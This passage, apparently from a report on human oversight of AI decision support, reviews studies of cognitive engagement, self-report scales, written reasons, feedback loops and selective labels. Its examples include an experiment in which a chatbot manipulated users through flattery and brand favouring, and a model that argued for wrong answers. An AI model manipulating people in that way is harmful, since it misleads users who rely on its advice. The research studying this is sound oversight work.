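Results since 2021 have been mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which leave the person to work out the rest. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. This fits poorly with the theory behind cognitive forcing, which predicts that the extra work should help. The complete solution may have been easier to check.

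Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing also failed in a trial with physicians.

Their own preregistered experiment tested warnings about a chatbot's behaviour rather than explanations of its advice. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate tool monitored the conversation. One group had no help from it. The others learned about such tactics beforehand or received a warning when one occurred, and in each case the tool either invited them to reflect or required a response.

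Participants without help followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Those who got a warning at the time, with no response required, followed 53.7%, the only significant reduction. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. The trial found no evidence that requiring a response made the warnings more effective, but it was too small to show that it made them less effective.

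Eighty per cent of participants never flagged a message as manipulative, and warnings did not significantly change how aware people said they had been. An evaluation based on flags or reported awareness would therefore have missed the fall in compliance. But that fall doesn't prove that warned participants reasoned better about the advice. Compliance was measured only for steered recommendations, so it would also have fallen if participants had become warier of everything the chatbot suggested.

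Miller gives a reason not to treat slow deliberation as the goal. He cites a gastroenterology study in which intuition produced significantly better diagnoses than deliberately testing hypotheses, and argues that experts use intuition to generate options before examining them. An enforced pause would not have helped the expert who caught a double-counted allowance in four seconds.

### An engagement score made of switched answers

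Some studies report engagement as a single number. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested six kinds of decision support and reported significant increases in engagement for four of them. They asked 108 people, in six groups of 18, which of two meals would better suit someone with type 2 diabetes. Each person answered 20 questions in three phases: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and after receiving one of the six kinds of support.

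Chen and colleagues say they compared the "engagement change" from the first phase to the second with the change from the first to the third. They do not define what is changing, and their list of measures contains accuracy and several questionnaires but nothing called engagement.

The "engagement change" is almost certainly the share of answers that people switched. Each group gave 18 × 20 = 360 answers per phase. Multiplying the six average changes for the second phase by 360 gives, allowing for rounding, 50, 36, 66, 26, 33 and 164, which add up to 375. The paper also reports how many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right when participants saw the AI's choice, and that total is 375 too. Because there were only two meals to choose from, every switched answer is included in that total.

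| Aid in the third phase | Switches, second phase | Switches, third phase | Reported effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | 50 | 24 | Significant increase |
| Labelled picture of the meals | 36 | 39 | No significant change |
| Confidence of AI and user | 66 | 12 | Significant increase |
| User rates both confidences | 26 | 2 | Significant increase |
| Reflective questions | 33 | 16 | Borderline |
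| Chart of past performance | 164 | 142 | Significant increase |

Chen and colleagues reported a "significant increase" between the two phases in four groups. The differences were statistically significant, but the number went down in all four groups.

The meaning of the fall in switching depends on which earlier phase the study compared with the third. If it used the first phase, as its label indicates, people who saw confidence levels went back to their original answer in at least 54 of 66 cases. If it used the second, few people changed their minds again after receiving the aid. A participant who rated both confidences said they had already made up their mind by the third phase, which fits the second reading better. But by then everyone was answering the same question for the third time, so switching would probably have declined without any aid.

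The score does not measure engagement in either case, since someone who compared the meals carefully and confirmed a correct first answer would not switch. It is also unclear why the chart group switched 46% of their answers in the second phase, when they had not yet seen the chart and random assignment should have made them similar to everyone else. That is close to the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two meals at random the second time.

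A more informative analysis of the same data shows that participants gave way to the AI about equally often whether or not it was right. They abandoned the right answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched to the right answer in 200 of the 481 cases (42%) where they were wrong and the AI was right. These figures are for a bare recommendation, and separate figures for each of the six aids would show whether any improved on it.

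### Incidental learning

People who think about advice often learn from it, even when they aren't trying to. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used this **incidental learning** as an indicator of cognitive engagement. If people had processed the AI's explanations, they should later do better on similar questions without help. People who had only glanced at an explanation could still make a better decision at the time by following the recommendation that came with it, but they should not do better on later questions.

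In three experiments, participants made decisions about nutrition with a simulated AI. Those who saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better decisions than people without help, but they did not learn. The same was true of those who chose first and then saw both, a form of cognitive forcing. Participants made better decisions and also learned only when they received an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer from it.

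The indicator has an advantage over clicks and dwell time because a reviewer can't raise it by leaving a panel open. It also separates copying a good answer from understanding why it is good, which accuracy during the task does not. The results suggest that the recommendation itself discourages people from using the explanation. Miller argues for a similar change of design, but does not test it, in which a system offers evidence for and against the options a person is considering and need not recommend any of them.

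In the benefits office, the test might begin with reviewers assessing a set of claims without flags. For the next month, explanations on ordinary flags would point out the difference between back payments and wages. The reviewers would then assess a new set without flags, as would colleagues who had done the same work without explanations. The comparison group is necessary because people also improve through practice.

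If an individual reviewer doesn't learn from the explanations, it is hard to tell why. An expert who already knows the rule on back payments won't learn anything from the explanation, however carefully they read it. Some explanations also contain only facts about one claimant, which wouldn't help with other claims. And if the system's explanations are wrong, a thoughtful reviewer may learn the mistake and do worse without the system than someone who ignored them.

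Positive results also cannot establish whether a reviewer thought about a particular refusal, because they show that people processed some of the explanations during the month but not which ones. The experiments used a simulated AI and an everyday subject that participants could learn about quickly. A reviewer with ten years' experience might need months to improve measurably, and by then training, new rules and conversations with colleagues could have caused the improvement.

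## Self-ratings and written reasons

An office can also ask reviewers about their own thinking, either with rating scales or by requiring written reasons for their decisions. Ratings are quick to collect and easy to average. Written reasons take longer, but they can contain facts about the claim that others can check. Both come from the reviewer being assessed, who may remember the work badly or want to look diligent.

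### Questionnaires for people who work with AI

Fischer and Schraffenberger argue for a dedicated questionnaire. They object that most evaluations of decision-support systems measure only whether the final decision was right, not how the person reached it. EEG and pupil measurements need equipment and expertise, whereas a questionnaire is cheap and could work with any system. They also think self-report is suited to measuring reflection and the feeling of control because both are subjective.

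They adapted candidate items from seven existing scales, mostly from education and healthcare. Reviewers would rate their agreement with statements such as "The DSS [decision-support system] helped me to explore alternative solutions" and "I feel in control of the decision".

Many of the items begin with "The DSS helped me to", because Fischer and Schraffenberger mainly want to know whether a system supports thinking. This wording works less well for finding out whether a reviewer thought. A benefits reviewer who ignored the system and recalculated the income on paper would have to disagree with these items. The alternative wording they discuss, "I evaluated the machine recommendation", would fit that reviewer better.

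Developing a scale involves writing items, reducing them to a workable set, and testing whether the result is reliable and valid. Fischer and Schraffenberger have only begun the first step. In March 2026, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues still described the scale as a proposal that needed validation (*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*).

Some of the items come from the AI Workflow Reflective Thinking Questionnaire, which is also unvalidated. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) wrote its 14 items for the experiment in *It makes you think*, in which 24 people used AI to shortlist charity grants or films. Half of them saw "provocations", short critiques of the AI's selection criteria. People who saw the critiques gave the item "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong" an average rating of 3.08 out of 5, compared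 with 4.08 for those who did not. Yet participants' remarks during the task suggested that the critiques had made them think.

Drosos and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that people may have relied too much on the critiques. Alternatively, reading several critiques may have given people a stricter idea of what "considering" an error involves, so they rated the same amount of thought lower. The result may also be due to chance. Only this item out of 14 showed a significant difference, and if the critiques had no effect and the items were independent, the probability of at least one significant difference would be about 51%.

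The best-known form for rating mental work is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own performance and effort, and their frustration. The full version weights the six ratings by how much each contributed to the workload, while a common short version averages them. These ratings measure workload, so a reviewer who spends twenty minutes assembling grounds for a refusal would score higher than an expert who takes four seconds.

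### Testing a single item

Suppose the benefits office has reviewers rate the statement "I considered that the suggestion could be wrong" from 1 to 5 after each claim. The office would need to check several properties of this item before using the ratings.

**Reliability** is the consistency of a measure when the thing it measures has not changed. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed and validated a 13-item scale for a concept related to cognitive engagement, people's general tendency to verify AI output, learn how AI works and reflect on its consequences. When 122 people completed it twice, two weeks apart, the total score had a reliability of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Single items ranged from 0.36 to 0.64, so an office would probably get noisier results from one item than from an average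 of several.

However, repeating the question two weeks later would be a poor test of the office's item, because engagement can change from one claim to the next and different ratings might both be accurate. The office could instead ask about the same claim again an hour later, or add a second item with nearly the same meaning.

**Convergent validity** means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. If the item has it, reviewers should give higher ratings on claims where they opened the payslip and the rule on back payments than on claims where they opened neither. Agreement only with other ratings would be less convincing. Lau and colleagues had people write a short reflection on AI, and their scale explained 9% of the variation in how deep people thought their own reflections were, but only 3% of the variation in depth as scored by a language model.

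A measure has **discriminant validity** if it does not simply track something else. If ratings on the office's item rose and fell with NASA-TLX scores, the item might be measuring workload. If the people who agreed with it most also claimed never to have disliked anyone, it might be measuring their wish to make a good impression. Lau and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between their scale and a standard questionnaire that measures this wish. But their participants were anonymous volunteers, and a benefits reviewer whose manager may read the ratings has more reason to try to make a good impression.

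**Predictive validity** means that a measure forecasts a relevant outcome. The natural outcome here is sensitivity (d′) on planted errors rather than the hit rate alone, because a reviewer who distrusts every flag could truthfully agree with the statement.

Lau and colleagues tested their scale on 191 people who judged whether 12 statements were true. Each extra point on the scale went with about 7 percentage points more accuracy, but the scale explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. Participants completed the scale after the task, so having just checked carefully may have led some to rate themselves higher. The scoring also counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so someone who guessed would tend to score higher than someone who admitted doubt. Part of the relationship between the scale and accuracy could therefore reflect decisiveness.

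### Comparing people and comparing claims

Even a valid item may be better at showing when a reviewer thought harder than at showing which reviewer thinks hardest. A simple model explains why:

rating = engagement with this claim + personal rating habit + random error

Self-ratings are better for comparing one person's checks than for comparing people, because some people rate more generously than others. One reviewer might rate a careful check 3 and a quick one 2, while a more generous reviewer rates the same two checks 5 and 4. Both correctly report that they engaged more in the careful check, but a manager comparing the two people would conclude that the generous reviewer's quick check was more thorough than the other's careful one. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another removes the effect of their generosity, as long as it stays constant. These differences in generosity are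 probably why thoroughness ratings in the coding-agent experiment could distinguish one participant's tasks but not different participants. Subtraction fails for a reviewer who always answers 5, because they can't give a more careful check a higher rating.

Many surveys nevertheless compare different people's self-ratings. *Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026) reports on 299 science and technology students at five North American universities. Those who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported lower cognitive engagement. They may have thought less, or they may have been franker about how little they thought. Comparing ratings alone cannot show which.

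Asking reviewers to rate themselves may also change how they work. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "question-behaviour effect", in which completing a questionnaire influences what people do next, possibly including how much they depend on an AI. A reviewer who must say after every claim whether they considered an error may start to consider one. Fischer and Schraffenberger would welcome this, and suggest using their scale as a checklist. It is a drawback for measurement, because the ratings would no longer describe how reviewers work when nobody asks. An office could estimate the effect by giving the questionnaire to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how well the two groups catch planted errors.

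### A survey of 319 knowledge workers

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited self-report study of thinking with AI. The researchers surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and had each describe three real tasks. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

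Participants were less likely to report critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI. They were more likely to report it when they felt confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output, and when they tended to reflect on their work. On the whole, they felt that AI made critical thinking easier.

These are correlations between people's reports about themselves at one point in time. Confidence in AI may discourage thinking, but people may also be confident about the tasks where the AI rarely fails and checking would achieve little. The survey has no independent record of whether the AI was right, so it cannot show which tasks deserved more thought.

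The 59% also includes more than cognitive engagement with a recommendation. When participants explained what they had done, 125 described checking the output against objective criteria and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. But 30 described writing or revising prompts, which need not involve judging whether an answer is right. Lee and colleagues gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which clarified the question but may have encouraged people to recognise such thinking in their own work. The researchers asked about actions that show critical thinking because they consider the thinking itself hard for people to observe and report.

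### Confidence and calibration

Reviewers can also rate how sure they are of a decision, and an office can compare these ratings with the results. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the program's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Participants saw a working function with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

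Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. For example, one function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each once. The incorrect assertion for it would reject a correct result if the first list contained a shared number twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw that assertion noticed the problem.

Pooled across participants, 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones were rejected. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.6, so participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but not well. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Experience with Python or with language models did not detectably affect accuracy.

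Review time was more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Participants who saw a comment describing only part of what the assertion required were more confident than those with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99), but less accurate than those whose comment described the assertion exactly. A benefits reviewer who reads a neat but incomplete explanation might likewise feel more confident without having checked anything.

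To measure exactly how overconfident reviewers were, an office would have to ask for their confidence as a percentage, because a rating of 4 out of 5 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. Reviewers are **well calibrated** if they are right in about 80% of the decisions where they report 80% confidence, and similarly at other levels.

But good calibration doesn't require engagement. A benefits reviewer who confirms every flag unread and reports 95% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated, because 95% of the flags are right. The office should also look at **resolution**, which is how much the chance of being right differs between decisions made with high and low confidence. The reviewer who always reports 95% has no resolution. One who reports 99% on a straightforward claim and 60% on a claim with an odd payslip has some, if the 60% decisions turn out wrong more often. A reviewer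 needs information about the individual claims to produce that difference, though it may be as superficial as the length of the file.

### What a written reason can show

Suppose a system flags a household for having an income of £2,900 a month, above the limit of £2,100. A reviewer overrides the flag and writes: "£900 of the March wage is one-off arrears. Regular income is £2,000, below the limit." The reviewer has given a fact about the claimant that was missing from the flag and explained why it changes the decision. Anyone with the payslip can verify that fact.

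A reason for accepting a flag can be just as informative. For example, "The February and March payslips show the same wage and no arrears" gives an alternative explanation for the high income and the evidence that rules it out, whereas "Income exceeds the limit" only repeats the flag.

An office could have assessors check whether each written reason contains a correct fact from the file, whether that fact would have been different if the flag were wrong, and whether the reviewer considered another explanation. People who catch an error often produce this kind of detail. When Kaufman and colleagues had ten developers talk through their judgements, the developers judged an assertion wrong 29 times, and 18 of those judgements involved a specific example on which the assertion would fail.

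The most familiar problem with written reasons is boilerplate. Reviewers who must write a reason a thousand times a month will soon have a stock sentence. The office can search for repeated text, but repetition doesn't prove disengagement, because many claims are over the limit for the same reason. A more useful test is to give an assessor one written reason and several files. If the assessor can't tell which file the reason belongs to, the reason is little evidence that the reviewer read that file.

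A reviewer may also decide first and look for reasons afterwards. Those reasons can be specific and accurate even though the reviewer chose them only because they support the flag. For example, the reviewer may cite the £2,900 on the payslip but omit the word "arrears" next to it. An assessor who checked only whether the quoted figure was correct would give this reason full marks.

Language models now make it easy to produce specific reasons. A drafting tool with access to the file can cite the date of the payslip and mention and reject an alternative before the reviewer has opened anything. These details are usually signs of care, but in this case they show only that the tool could read the file. If the tool also takes its income figure from the system that flagged the case, it may produce a persuasive defence of the same mistake. A ban on such tools would be hard to enforce, so an office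 might do better to ask a few reviewers about recent decisions in person.

Using a model to grade the reasons has problems too. Lau and colleagues had GPT-4o score their participants' written reflections, and its scores agreed well with those from Claude Opus 4.1 (0.79). That is evidence of reliability, but the two models could agree because both give fluent writing higher scores.

Narrower questions may produce better evidence than a blank "reason" field. Fischer and colleagues built a prototype for treating back pain that can ask questions such as whether a prediction changed the clinician's initial judgement and why. They also had a language model turn the evidence against a recommendation into a question, so that the clinician would have to address it. Six spine specialists who tried the prototype said its questions would mostly not help them reflect, because they raised points the specialists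 already considered or thought less important. The specialists saw some use for the questions as reminders, for example at the end of the day. A brief answer could therefore mean either that a specialist ignored the question or that they had already considered the point.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Even an honest and careful reviewer may be mistaken about why they made a decision. Nisbett and Wilson made the classic argument for this in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Applied to required justifications, it runs as follows:

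1. A written reason is evidence of engagement only if it correctly reports what led the reviewer to the decision.
2. People are aware of their judgements but have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce them.
3. When someone asks them why they made a judgement, they infer a cause from general ideas about what usually leads to such judgements.
4. They can make this inference, and believe it, even if the cause they name played no part.
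5. A sincere and plausible reason is therefore not evidence that the reviewer was engaged.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. This suggests that both groups were using the same general ideas about why people act as they do.

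Experiments on **choice blindness** support the claim that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the rejected one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In a study of moral opinions, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each person's survey answers. At least one reversal went unnoticed by 69% of participants, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

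The easiest claim to overstate is that people lack access to their own reasons. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they gave had to be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can be right about a cause when it is noticeable and plausible, and the words "arrears, one-off" on a payslip are both. Their argument is more worrying for influences that reviewers wouldn't think to mention. A reviewer may confirm a refusal largely because the screen already says "refuse", while sincerely giving the payslip as the reason, so written reasons are a poor way to detect automation bias.

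Defenders of written reasons can also deny that a reason must report what caused the decision. Suppose an experienced reviewer has a hunch that a flag is wrong, looks for the problem and finds that the March wage includes arrears. That reason may not explain where the hunch came from, but it is an excellent justification for paying the claimant. An appeals tribunal needs to know whether the facts support the decision, and can check this without knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

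The reply works only if somebody checks the reasons, because people can also produce plausible justifications for wrong decisions. If the reviewer wrote the reason themselves, a correct and specific one shows that they had found a relevant fact by the time they wrote it, but not that they knew it when they decided. The office could narrow this gap by asking for the reason before the decision takes effect and recording whether the reviewer changes their mind while writing. If a reviewer sets out to justify a refusal, reads the payslip properly for the first time and then cancels the refusal, the requirement to give a reason has made them engage with the case.

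### Reasons for overrides or for every decision

If reviewers must give written reasons only when they override the system, accepting a flag takes one click and overriding it takes several minutes of writing. A tired reviewer who mildly suspects that a flag is wrong then has an incentive to accept it. Many offices would still be tempted by this rule, because overrides are far rarer than acceptances and disagreement seems to need more explanation.

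In signal detection terms, the rule would probably raise the reviewer's criterion without improving their sensitivity. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.64 catches 25 of the 50 wrong flags and overrides 47 or 48 of the 950 correct ones. If the extra writing made this reviewer more cautious, so that they overrode only 1% of correct flags, they would catch about 12 wrong flags and override nine or ten correct ones. Correct decisions would rise from about 928 to 953 and the remaining overrides would look better justified, but 13 more claimants would wrongly lose money.

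If the office is worried about overreliance, the rule also collects evidence from the wrong cases, because the 38 or so incorrect refusals that this reviewer confirmed would have no written reasons.

Requiring a reason for every decision prevents reviewers from accepting a flag with just a click, but writing 1,000 reasons a month would take about 33 hours at two minutes each, so reviewers would have a strong incentive to use boilerplate. Accepting a flag would also still take less effort than overriding it, because a reviewer who accepts can copy the system's explanation instead of writing a new one.

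A third option is to ask for reasons on a random sample of decisions and to tell reviewers which decisions were sampled only after they have made them. With a 10% sample, the writing would take a little over three hours a month, and reviewers couldn't avoid it by accepting. They might still open the file for the first time only when asked for reasons, but the document log would record that. Lee and colleagues took a similar precaution in their survey by making participants explain either a yes or a no answer to the question about critical thinking, so they couldn't avoid writing by choosing one over the other.

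A random sample would contain only about five of the month's 50 wrong flags, so the office would probably want to add some planted errors. The effects described here are inferred from the effort each rule demands and may be smaller in practice, so the office could also assign the three rules to different reviewers at random and compare their hits and false alarms.

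## Feedback loops between reviewer, system and outcome

Reviewers who never learn the outcomes of their decisions can stop catching errors without noticing. In the benefits office, information about errors can come back through three feedback loops. In the outcome loop, the reviewer learns whether an earlier decision was right, for example because an assessor has decided the claim again. In the correction loop, the reviewer's overrides go to the system's maintainers, who may then fix the fault that caused the wrong flags. In the appeal loop, a claimant contests a refusal, and the tribunal's ruling can reach both the reviewer and the maintainers.

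### What the office can log

For the outcome loop, the office can record how long each outcome takes to arrive, what share of decisions ever get one, and whether the reviewer opened it. These figures describe the reviewer's opportunities to learn, while evidence of engagement comes from how they check later claims. If a reviewer learns that a claimant's unusually high March wage included arrears, and then starts opening the payslip on other claims with one unusually high month, the outcome has changed how they check. Delay makes this less likely, because a reviewer who hears after four months has handled another 4,000 flags and may not remember the payslip.

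The office can measure the correction loop by recording what share of overrides the maintainers examined, what share led to a change in the system, and how often the same error came back. Recurrence is the most useful measure because maintainers can mark a correction as dealt with without fixing anything. These records also help explain changes in the override rate. If the maintainers fix the back-payment error, overrides should fall even though the reviewer checks as carefully as before. If they ignore forty reports of it, a reviewer who stops writing detailed reasons may have concluded that nobody reads them.

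Acting on every correction would be a mistake, though. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.64 gets about 93% of decisions right, but 95% of the flags are already right, so retraining the system on this reviewer's decisions would give it worse examples than its own output. Somebody has to check the corrections first, and also some of the acceptances, because wrong refusals that the reviewer missed go back to the system marked as confirmed.

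For the appeal loop, the office can record how many refusals claimants appeal, how many appeals succeed and how long a ruling takes. A successful appeal against a confirmed refusal identifies an error the reviewer missed, and the office can look up which documents the reviewer opened and what reason they wrote. A low number of appeals is much harder to interpret.

### Adapting when the system gets worse

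The most informative thing to look for in any of these loops is whether the reviewer adapts when the system's reliability changes. While the system is reliable, someone who confirms flags from habit and an expert who recognises a sound flag in four seconds may both get good results. Their results should diverge when the system starts to make more mistakes, because only the expert is looking at evidence that would reveal those mistakes.

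The override rate is a poor measure of adaptation. Suppose a software update raises the share of wrong flags from 5% to 20%. Even a reviewer who notices no change will override more flags, because more of them look wrong. A reviewer who has adapted will also override flags on weaker suspicion. The table gives the calculated best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.64 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad.

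| Situation | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags overridden | Overrides per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of flags wrong, best threshold for that rate | 17% | 0.4% | 13 |
| 20% wrong, threshold unchanged | 17% | 0.4% | 37 |
| 20% wrong, threshold adjusted | 49% | 4.8% | 137 |

A reviewer who keeps the old threshold overrides nearly three times as many flags as before, so the increase alone doesn't show adaptation. To tell whether the reviewer has adapted, the office again needs planted errors or claims that assessors have decided from scratch.

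Adaptation should also be selective. If only the flags that depend on the payroll feed have got worse, an engaged reviewer will check those more closely and treat housing flags as before, while a reviewer who has only become wary will reject more flags of every kind. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found signs of this wariness when reanalysing an experiment on judging art. Participants who did better when the AI's advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a rank correlation of −0.42).

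Liu proposes measuring adaptation by dividing performance after a change in reliability by performance before it. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the share of correct AI advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty trials. Players chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. They therefore kept 0.30 of their earlier performance at first and 0.47 by the end, or about 0.39 across all ten trials. The late improvement suggests that some players were adapting. The moves they picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop in quality, so the decline came from how they used the advice.

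This measure overstates the harm done by the bad advice, because the baseline includes the benefit of good advice. A player who ignored the AI from the twenty-first trial onward would return to their unaided level and still register a loss. Comparing the players' results with their own unaided choices would separate the loss of good advice from the harm done by bad advice.

Reviewers also need a way to find out when reliability has changed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an assistant and then revise their answers. In some conditions the assistant was a language model that always argued for the right answer, and in others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned after each conversation whether their revised answer was correct,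 the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants' reliance tended to start high rather than build gradually, and it fell only when they had evidence of mistakes. They had little chance of spotting mistakes themselves, because the questions were deliberately difficult. Students in a trial run got only 47% right with two options to choose from. A benefits reviewer with the payslip on the screen has a better chance, but one who never learns the outcomes and can't check the facts may fail to adjust their reliance despite thinking hard.

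### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports a randomised experiment on whether physicians notice when an AI becomes less reliable. The results given here come from Neely's (2026) commentary on the paper, *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability was lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, while eighteen (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

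The physicians' decisions changed more than these answers suggest. In the final block the AI was always wrong, so the physicians could be correct only by rejecting its answer. If the 58% is the average for that block, they rejected at least 58% of the AI's answers. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they cannot have rejected more than 29%. Their override rate therefore at least doubled, although most of them did not report that anything had happened.

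The physicians may have judged each recording partly by ear and disagreed with the AI more often because it was wrong more often, like the benefits reviewer who keeps the same threshold. That requires some engagement with the individual case. To conclude that the system has broken down, they would also have to connect the disagreements and treat the next recommendation differently. A hospital that only asked physicians whether the AI had deteriorated would miss their engagement with individual cases. If it only counted overrides, it could mistake that engagement for a recognition that the system had broken down.

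Some of the physicians made their own judgement before they saw the AI's answer. This form of cognitive forcing did not improve performance. In the final block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The commentary gives no margin of error for this gap, and with 48 people in total, that margin could be quite wide.

In the final block the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the task harder as well as the AI less reliable. Neely notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most real systems do. An abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so the result from the six volunteers is discouraging. Neely doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better, but the experiment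 did not test claims assessors.

### Refusals that nobody appeals

In the benefits office's records, a wrongly refused claimant who never appeals looks the same as one the office rightly refused. Researchers call this the **selective labels** problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who used it in 2017 for bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues had to work around the same problem with detained defendants. Child-welfare agencies face it too. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that they observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the calls they chose to investigate.

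Sometimes the record also depends on what the affected person does. In an example from *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), a lender must approve a loan and the applicant must accept the terms before the lender can learn whether the applicant defaults. Similarly, the benefits office learns of a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals.

Suppose one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals, and all of them win. Out of 1,000 flags, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.64 confirms 927 or 928 refusals, 25 of them wrongly. Five of those 25 claimants win an appeal, so the office sees an error rate of about 0.5% when the real one is 2.7%. The office sees none of the reviewer's 47 or 48 mistaken overrides, because claimants who are paid do not appeal.

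Appeal results can also give a misleading ranking of reviewers. Two reviewers might each confirm 25 wrong refusals. One handles claims from a district with a busy advice centre, where 40% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, and the tribunal reverses ten refusals. The other handles claims from a district where 8% appeal, and the tribunal reverses two. The first reviewer looks five times as careless. An analyst could try to adjust for such differences, but only those the office records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a related obstacle in court data, where a judge may have seen information about a defendant that the database lacks.

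Selective labels cause more harm if the office also uses its records to train the system. The cases of the 20 wrongly refused claimants who did not appeal would enter the training data as correct refusals, and the system would learn to refuse more people like them.

The office can check its decisions more easily than a court can, because a claimant's entitlement usually depends on facts that existed when the reviewer made the decision. Assessors can therefore decide a random sample of unappealed refusals again, but they will still miss some errors because sometimes only the claimant has the decisive document.

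### Umpires under electronic review

Reviewers may also behave differently because they know someone might check them. Tennis offers unusually good evidence on this, because a camera system called Hawk-Eye records where every ball lands, whether or not a player disputes the call, so researchers avoid the selective-labels problem. From 2006, many tournaments let players challenge a limited number of calls and showed Hawk-Eye's result on a screen in the stadium. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared the officials' initial calls in 109 matches without such challenges and 589 matches with them.

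Officials called more of the closest balls "in" once players could challenge their calls. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points.

This is probably because the two mistakes have different consequences for the official. When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" during a rally was out, the point is settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Within matches, officials' later calls shifted away from the type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

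Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became careless because the system would catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. But for serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Tournaments also did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers looked only at events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift towards calling balls "in" was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

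In signal detection terms, the officials mainly moved their criterion. Something similar could happen in the benefits office, where tribunals reverse refusals but never payments. A reviewer who dislikes being reversed can avoid it by overriding more flags, whether or not the flags are correct. Fewer appeals would then succeed, so the reviewer would seem more careful, but the office would pay more people who were not entitled to the money.

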